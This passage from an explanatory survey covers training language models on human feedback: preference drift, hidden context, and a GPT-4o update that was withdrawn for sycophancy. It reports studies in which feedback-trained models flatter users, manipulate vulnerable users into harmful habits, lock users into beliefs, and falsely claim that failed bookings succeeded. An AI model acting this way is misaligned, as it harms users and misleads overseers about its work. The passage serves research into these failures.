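Here t_i is the time step when someone judged pair i, T is the current time step, and m_i is the DPO margin for that pair. The discount γ is between 0 and 1, and at 0.95 a pair's weight halves roughly every 13.5 steps.

Suppose a dataset has equal amounts of data from each of 100 steps, and people reverse their preferences at step 81. Only 20% of the labels reflect the new preference, so ordinary DPO learns the old one. If each label's weight is multiplied by γ = 0.95 for every step of its age, the recent labels receive about 65% of the total weight, and training favours the new preference.

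Son and colleagues tested this on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They simulated a change in preferences by labelling earlier pairs with one public reward model and later pairs with another. When the change was recent and affected most of the pairs, the discounted method predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO. In one dataset, the two methods performed about equally well when the change affected 70% of pairs or fewer. In another test, survey answers shifted gradually from American opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method stayed above 60% accuracy, while ordinary DPO reached about 55%. Adding the date to each prompt didn't meaningfully help ordinary DPO.

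These experiments show that out-of-date preference pairs can mislead direct training. They don't show how quickly human preferences change, because nobody changed their mind, and reversing 80% or 90% of the labels is an extreme change. It is also still unknown whether discounting produces better answers, because the researchers measured only the accuracy of the implicit reward, which Rafailov and colleagues found to be almost unrelated to the quality of a policy's responses.

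Discounting also discards information. With γ at 0.95, 100 steps of data are about as informative as 39 equally weighted steps. Discounting didn't hurt accuracy when Son and colleagues tested it on data with fixed preferences, but it might for a developer with fewer labels. Their upper bound on the policy's shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, whereas methods that assume fixed preferences can achieve a bound that shrinks with the square root. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four times.

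The same weights can be used in a reward model's loss, so they are no reason to prefer direct training. For both approaches, the best treatment of old data depends on why the signal went wrong. If the policy has changed but people haven't, old comparisons remain valid, and the results of the iterated experiment support keeping them all. If people have changed, the old comparisons should get less weight. A developer needs a test like rejudging old pairs to know which case applies.

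### When the model changes what people want

People's preferences can change for reasons outside an AI system's control, but the system can also change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this second case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, but seeing them would make him believe them and want more.

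Training on Bob's live reactions maximises the sum of his ratings, with each one made in his state of mind h_t at that moment. Training against a reward model learned at the start uses his initial state of mind, h_0, throughout:

$$U_{\text{live}} = \sum_t R_{h_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad\qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{h_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

R is the rating of an action a_t that takes the world from situation s_t to s_{t+1}. In the example, Bob rates the first conspiracy theory −100 and every later one +100, so showing him two earns a total of 0 and showing him three earns 100. If leaving him alone earns 0, a system that plans at least three steps ahead gets the most reward by converting him, even though every rating was sincere and up to date.

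The fixed reward model avoids this if Bob is a sceptic when the developer collects his feedback, because it will always give conspiracy theories low scores. If he already believes them at that point, the system will keep him believing them, and will push him back towards them if he later changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining the reward model may not help, since Bob will keep saying he wants conspiracy theories for as long as the system keeps him convinced.

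Optimizing a fixed reward can also change a person's preferences so that the reward no longer represents them. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that follows his original ambition keeps him writing poetry even when he is miserable.

Standard RLHF usually rewards one response at a time, which rules out gradual persuasion over many responses. But annotators judge a response after reading it, so it can still earn a higher rating by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient facts. Optimizing only for the immediate reward can even favor some kinds of influence. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks right away but reduces trust later, and a system that ignores later effects isn't penalized for that loss of trust.

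Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each could either reward influence that the person might object to or make the system too cautious to be useful. The strictest option allows the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system. This would stop the system from acting in Bob's case, because his sceptical and believing selves want opposite things.

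These examples are deliberately simple and use invented ratings, so they prove that such incentives can exist, but not how strong they are in real products. They do show that people can keep approving of what a system does even when it isn't serving them well, so continued approval is not a sufficient defence of live feedback.

### Does raw feedback escape drift?

Cursor's Tab is a favourable case for raw feedback because Cursor replaces each version within about two hours, so the policy has little time to move away from the outputs people have judged. If programmers start writing code differently, the suggestions they accept will change too. The benefit comes from renewing the feedback quickly. A year-old set of preference pairs is also raw feedback, but it can go out of date just as a year-old reward model can.

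Very recent feedback may also reflect short-lived preferences. People sometimes like a change because it is new, and Nie and colleagues tested each version for only seven days, too short to distinguish novelty from a lasting improvement. Averaging feedback over a longer period reduces the effect of short-lived preferences but responds more slowly to real changes. Suppose the share of people who prefer short answers is near 50% and rises by one percentage point a week. The table shows how far an average would lag behind the current share, and the average's typical random error, for two volumes of feedback.

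| Weeks averaged | Average lag | Random error, 100 judgments a week | Random error, 10,000 judgments a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 5.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 4 | 1.5 points | 2.5 points | 0.25 points |
| 16 | 7.5 points | 1.25 points | 0.13 points |

With 100 judgments a week, averaging over about four weeks gives the smallest overall error, but with 10,000 it is best to use the latest week alone. A product with millions of users can therefore follow a change much faster than a small team of annotators, whether it trains on users' reactions directly or through a user signal model. The calculation counts only random error, so a developer who relies on it can still be misled by a fashion that most users share.

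The mix of users changes as well. If people who dislike a chatbot's style stop using it, more of the feedback comes from people who like it, and approval can rise without anyone changing their mind. Paid annotators don't leave for this reason, so their judgments are a useful check on users' reactions.

A developer can manage drift in a reward model by testing it on a small sample of new labels, as Meta did, and retraining it before the policy learns from outdated scores. But a reward model can also score any number of new responses without new human judgments, so the policy can change a lot before anyone notices a problem. Tab can't drift this way because each update requires new reactions from programmers.

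Neither raw human feedback nor a learned reward model shows whether users' preferences are their own or a product of the language model. A developer could measure the model's influence by keeping a random group of users on an old version for several months while the rest received updates. Both groups would then judge the same pairs of replies without knowing which version had written them. If enough people remained in both groups for a fair comparison, a consistent difference in their choices would show how far the newer models had changed users' preferences.

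## Whether models respond better to their users

A model can respond well to its users in three senses:

- *Immediate approval.* Users like the answer when they read it.
- *Individual fit.* The answer suits the person who asked, even if most other users would want something different.
- *Endorsement on reflection.* The person would still approve of the answer after learning the relevant facts and seeing its consequences.

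Suppose someone shows a chatbot an angry message they are about to send to a colleague. They would probably like it if the chatbot praised the message. A reply in their usual preferred tone and length would suit them. Advice to wait until tomorrow might annoy them tonight, but they might be grateful for it next week. A thumbs-up records only how they felt tonight. Training can raise immediate approval, as the extra hearts for Meta's chatbot showed, but a model can win more approval while serving its users worse.

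### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The update flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and pushed them towards rash decisions (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes, including some involving users' stored memories and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

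The update's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the checks before release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who chat with each model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the users' favourable reactions and decided to launch.

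The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak safeguard against sycophancy because flattery can improve all the measures OpenAI uses in such tests: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. The ratings are also the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to training. OpenAI could therefore learn from good results that training had raised approval, but not whether greater sycophancy was the reason.

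The case doesn't show how much of the problem came from user feedback. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that each may have contributed in combination with the others. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.5 above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.2. Any one change leaves the honest reply 0.3 ahead, but all three together put the flattering reply 0.1 ahead. To measure the effect of the thumbs reward, OpenAI would have to train the same update without that reward, which it doesn't report doing.

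It is also a poor test of raw feedback. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes new replies that no user has rated. OpenAI therefore probably trained a model to predict the ratings, although its account doesn't mention one.

People disagree about whether to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings at all. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, said that including thumbs-up data is risky because he doubts anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI maintains that the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's reason supports using thumbs-down ratings to find faults, while Lowe's objection concerns rewarding whatever earns a thumbs-up. But a thumbs-down doesn't always indicate a fault, since a user may give one to an accurate but unwelcome correction.

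OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and allowing behaviour problems to block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It did not announce that it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

### How people rate sycophantic answers

Controlled experiments provide clearer evidence that people reward sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

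Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and, where the researchers report a percentage, were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. But in the live conversations, sycophancy strengthened their belief that they were right by 25% and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 10%. These effects were larger for the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

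Many participants didn't recognise the flattery and often described the sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest. People who press thumbs-up for such an answer may believe they are rewarding impartial advice, so asking users to rate answers for honesty might not help much. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but sycophancy changed both groups' judgments by about the same amount.

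These experiments do not support the earlier conjecture that people reward sycophancy more when they judge replies to their own messages. The sycophantic replies gained 0.46 points on a seven-point scale when participants discussed their own conflicts, and 0.64 and 0.90 points when they imagined someone else's. The results are only weak evidence against the conjecture, because the experiments with imagined conflicts also used different replies and a single message instead of a conversation.

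The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often interpreted attempts at neutral replies as approval. Some participants may also have been right to become more confident, since it is unclear who was at fault in their real conflicts. Nobody trained a model on these ratings. The experiments show that people's ratings favour sycophancy, and the earlier amplification theorem explains how training could turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour.

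### When users want different things

A model that never flatters anyone can still suit most of its users and fail the rest. Suppose 60% of users want brief answers and 40% want long ones, and all of them choose the length they want whenever they compare two answers. Brief answers win 60% of the pooled comparisons, so a reward model scores them log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above long ones. If the starting model writes brief and long answers equally often, the best policy gives these results:

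| What the policy learns from | Users wanting brief answers who get them | Users wanting long answers who get them | All users who get what they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled feedback, β = 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Pooled feedback, β = 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 60% |
| Feedback plus each user's preference | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Stronger optimisation satisfies more users overall, but it does so by almost never giving the minority the response it prefers. Training with DPO on the same pooled comparisons gives the same results. No value of β can satisfy more than 60% of users, because a policy that can't distinguish the two groups has to respond to both in the same way.

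A model can satisfy both groups if it has information about the user, even if that information is imperfect. If the model guesses each person's preference correctly 80% of the time, 80% of each group will get the length they want. If its guesses are right less than 60% of the time, giving everyone brief answers would satisfy more people. Users can also supply the information by asking for a short answer.

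Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for information that affects people's judgments but doesn't reach the reward model. In this example, the hidden context is which group a user belongs to. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of responses, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by a voting rule, the *Borda count*:

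$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of possible responses, and P(a ≻ b) is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a to b. The Borda count is therefore a response's average chance of winning a comparison. With only two responses, it gives the same result as a majority vote.

A majority vote doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose including the information lowers the chatbot's benefit by 1 point for each of the 80% who don't need it and raises it by 20 points for each of the other 20%. The average user gains 3.2 points, but answers with the information lose 80% of comparisons,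 so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

A proof shows that no method can recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons in every case, however many are collected, because a comparison records which answer someone chose but not how much it mattered to them. Giving extra weight to strong preferences isn't always safe either, since the people with the most extreme preferences could then determine what everyone gets.

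A developer can at least detect that people are judging by different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. When they mixed Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness with those for harmlessness, without labeling them, the share of variation in scores explained by the responses fell to 0.53, from 0.89 and 0.77 for the separate sets. They then ranked responses by the low end of each range. With one version of the method, the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 13% of prompts designed to defeat safety training, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two percentage points.

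### Hidden context without a reward model

Direct training doesn't avoid the problem. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO's implicit reward also ranks responses by their Borda count. One of their examples has three equally large groups of people who read summaries:

| Summary | Value to group A | Value to group B | Value to group C | Average value |
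|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value. But if each group chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so DPO ranks them highest. The lead is tiny in this example, but choosing the summary with the highest reward from several would still pick the medium one every time. The ranking can also depend on which responses the developer chose to compare, even with unlimited data.

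The usual way to avoid this is to record some information about the judges. Knowing that the same person made two judgments is enough for an approximate correction to DPO. Shirali and colleagues propose a way to find exactly the policy with the highest average value, which is to collect a judgment from every group on each pair and train only on the pairs where all the groups agree. They prove that with more than three groups, any direct loss of this kind has to discard the disagreements, which can waste nearly all the data. In the summary example, all three groups would agree on a comparison between a short and a long summary less than 2% of the time.

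Reward models have an advantage here because a developer can train one for each group on all of that group's judgments, then average their scores. The developer can still train the policy with DPO by using the averaged scores to relabel the preference pairs. But this approach requires training and storing several reward models and knowing which group each person belongs to.

Shirali and colleagues also tested a single reward model and DPO on simulated groups that preferred long, short or medium-length text. They measured how often each method's reward ranked a test pair in the same order as the three groups' average preference. With pooled labels, the reward model matched the average on 89.6% of pairs and DPO on 67.4%. With only labels that all three groups agreed on, the figures rose to 93.9% and 71.7%. The researchers could keep drawing simulated judgments until the groups agreed, which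 would be expensive or impossible with real people. The gap between the reward model and DPO was much larger than the gain from unanimous labels, although length is unusually simple for a reward model to learn.

### Who leaves feedback

Pooled feedback reflects what most people who give feedback prefer, which may not be what most users prefer. Suppose the 60% of users who want brief answers rate 1% of the replies they receive, while the 40% who want long answers rate 2%. The minority then supplies 57% of the ratings, and training will favour long answers. A few users may also distort feedback deliberately.

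Satisfied users seldom say so. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They found that 1.25% of messages expressed satisfaction, while 26.5% repeated a request with a correction or clarification. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were corrected or clarified requests. Written feedback therefore comes disproportionately from people who didn't get what they wanted and kept trying, while those who got a good answer or gave up may leave without commenting.

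A developer can correct for differences between groups by giving more weight to those that react less often, but only if it knows which group each user belongs to. Asking a random sample of users for their opinions would help if enough of them answered.

### Learning from each user's history

Real users are split about as evenly as those in the 60/40 example. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise users' preferences from their past conversations. In a random sample of 5,000 users, 49.9% seemed to prefer expansive answers, 36.0% concise ones, and 14.1% had no clear preference. Among those with a preference, the split is 58% to 42%, this time in favour of long answers.

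The researchers call such a summary a *persona* and use it in two training methods, together called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI).

In *user-guided rewrites*, a user corrects or clarifies their request, and the model rewrites its previous reply accordingly. The two replies then form a preference pair, with the rewrite marked as preferred.

*User-based rewards* can use requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 replies, and an existing reward model scores them while taking the user's persona into account. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies become the winner and loser.

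Both methods then use DPO with the persona added to the prompt, so the model can learn to answer the same request differently for different people. Jin and colleagues tested this with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 preferred each version's replies to ChatGPT's original ones. Except in the last two rows, the models had only the current conversation as input.

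| Training method | Fit with the persona | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| Reward model without personas | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| User-guided rewrites | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| User-based rewards | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |
| User-guided rewrites, with the persona also supplied for each reply | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |
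| User-based rewards, with the persona also supplied for each reply | 62.3% | 44.7% | 52.5% |

Users' feedback clearly helped the rewrites, raising the overall figure by 5.7 points. Adding personas to the reward model raised the overall figure by 3.4 points and the fit with the persona by 8.3. Neither method was clearly better overall. User-based rewards produced a better fit when the model saw only the current conversation, but the difference disappeared once the model also received the persona.

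The user-guided method relied heavily on reward models, although it looks like direct training on what people said. Jin and colleagues used reward models to filter out poor prompts and rewrites that were worse than the originals. Training improved the results of their user-based tests by 23.4 points with this filtering, but by only 2.5 points without it. Much of what users write is apparently too noisy to train on without filtering.

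Personal information made little difference on general requests. On AlpacaEval 2, training with user-based rewards gave a length-corrected win rate of 77.9%, compared with 77.0% for the reward model without personas and 35.2% for user-guided rewrites. Almost all of the advantage on that benchmark therefore came from training on fresh replies scored by a reward model.

It is less certain that the answers suited the original users. The researchers replaced ChatGPT's replies in the training conversations with replies from Llama, so some users' complaints may not have applied to the new replies. A language model also inferred the personas used for judging. In a human study, ten people preferred the trained models' replies to those from the original Llama 73–74% of the time, but they were judging on behalf of other people, so the original users might not have agreed.

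### When a model learns whom to manipulate

A model that can recognise what each user wants can also recognise which users will reward bad advice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 using KTO, which accepts single positive or negative ratings. After each round, they collected ratings of the new model's conversations and trained it again. They used the simulated ratings directly, without a separate reward model.

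Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In one setting, users described a harmful habit to a therapy chatbot. Some users were easy to influence and gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habit, while the others gave good ratings for sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, the model learned to encourage their habits while still giving appropriate advice to everyone else. It identified these users from clues in their background information, even when that information didn't directly describe them as gullible.

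Being few in number gave vulnerable users little protection. In the ideal solution to the penalised objective, the policy adjusts its answers to each prompt separately. If a prompt reveals that the user will reward encouragement, the number of other users who would object doesn't affect the solution. A developer who looks only at averages could easily miss the change. If approval among the vulnerable 2% rose from 30% to 90%, approval among all users would rise by 1.2 percentage points, which would look like a modest success in an A/B test.

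Williams and colleagues tried two main safeguards:

- *More safety training.* They mixed in existing examples of safe and unsafe answers, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on public tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
- *Filtering.* GPT-4o-mini removed conversations in which it judged the model's behaviour harmful. This often helped, but it also had an unwanted effect in a setting where the chatbot's booking tool always failed. Without filtering, the model learned to claim that bookings had succeeded. With filtering, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of making a booking.

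Standard tests often showed no increase in sycophancy or toxicity after training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores didn't change, because the test prompts didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

Annotators are harder to target individually than users. The policy's input normally contains no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Anthropic's early crowdworkers were an exception, because their conversations with the model could reveal something about them.

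The experiment can't show how often this would happen in a real product, because the researchers decided which simulated users would reward harm and chose settings where they expected problems. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful, but all of these models are now old. The result still matters because the models learned to identify the vulnerable users during training without being told to look for them.

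### Approval and regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million real users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that might lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't truly their own, or act against their values. They call this *disempowerment potential* rather than disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what a person believed or did afterwards.

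Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some conversations, the model confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages, which users seemed to send with few or no changes.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds received thumbs-up more often than average. Training a model on those ratings could therefore lead to more such conversations. Sharma and colleagues also found people who regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. Some said that the message didn't sound like them or that they should have trusted their own intuition. These cases show that people can later regret using an answer they first approved of, though the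 users who expressed regret weren't necessarily the ones who had pressed thumbs-up.

The higher ratings may have other explanations. Disempowerment potential was most common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, and people may give a thumbs-up more readily when they discuss personal matters. The researchers found that such conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but they note that the kinds of people who leave feedback may also have changed.

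Some users may also want to hand over a decision and remain content with that choice. Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgments and actions that conflict with the person's values. Applying that standard requires knowing those values, but a model may already have influenced what people say they value.

Replacing user ratings with a more carefully trained reward model might not be enough to prevent answers that could disempower users. Sharma and colleagues used artificial prompts to test a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more disempowerment potential, and it didn't reliably discourage such answers. A developer who adds this kind of reward to balance users' thumbs-up ratings still needs to check whether both rewards favour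 disempowering answers.
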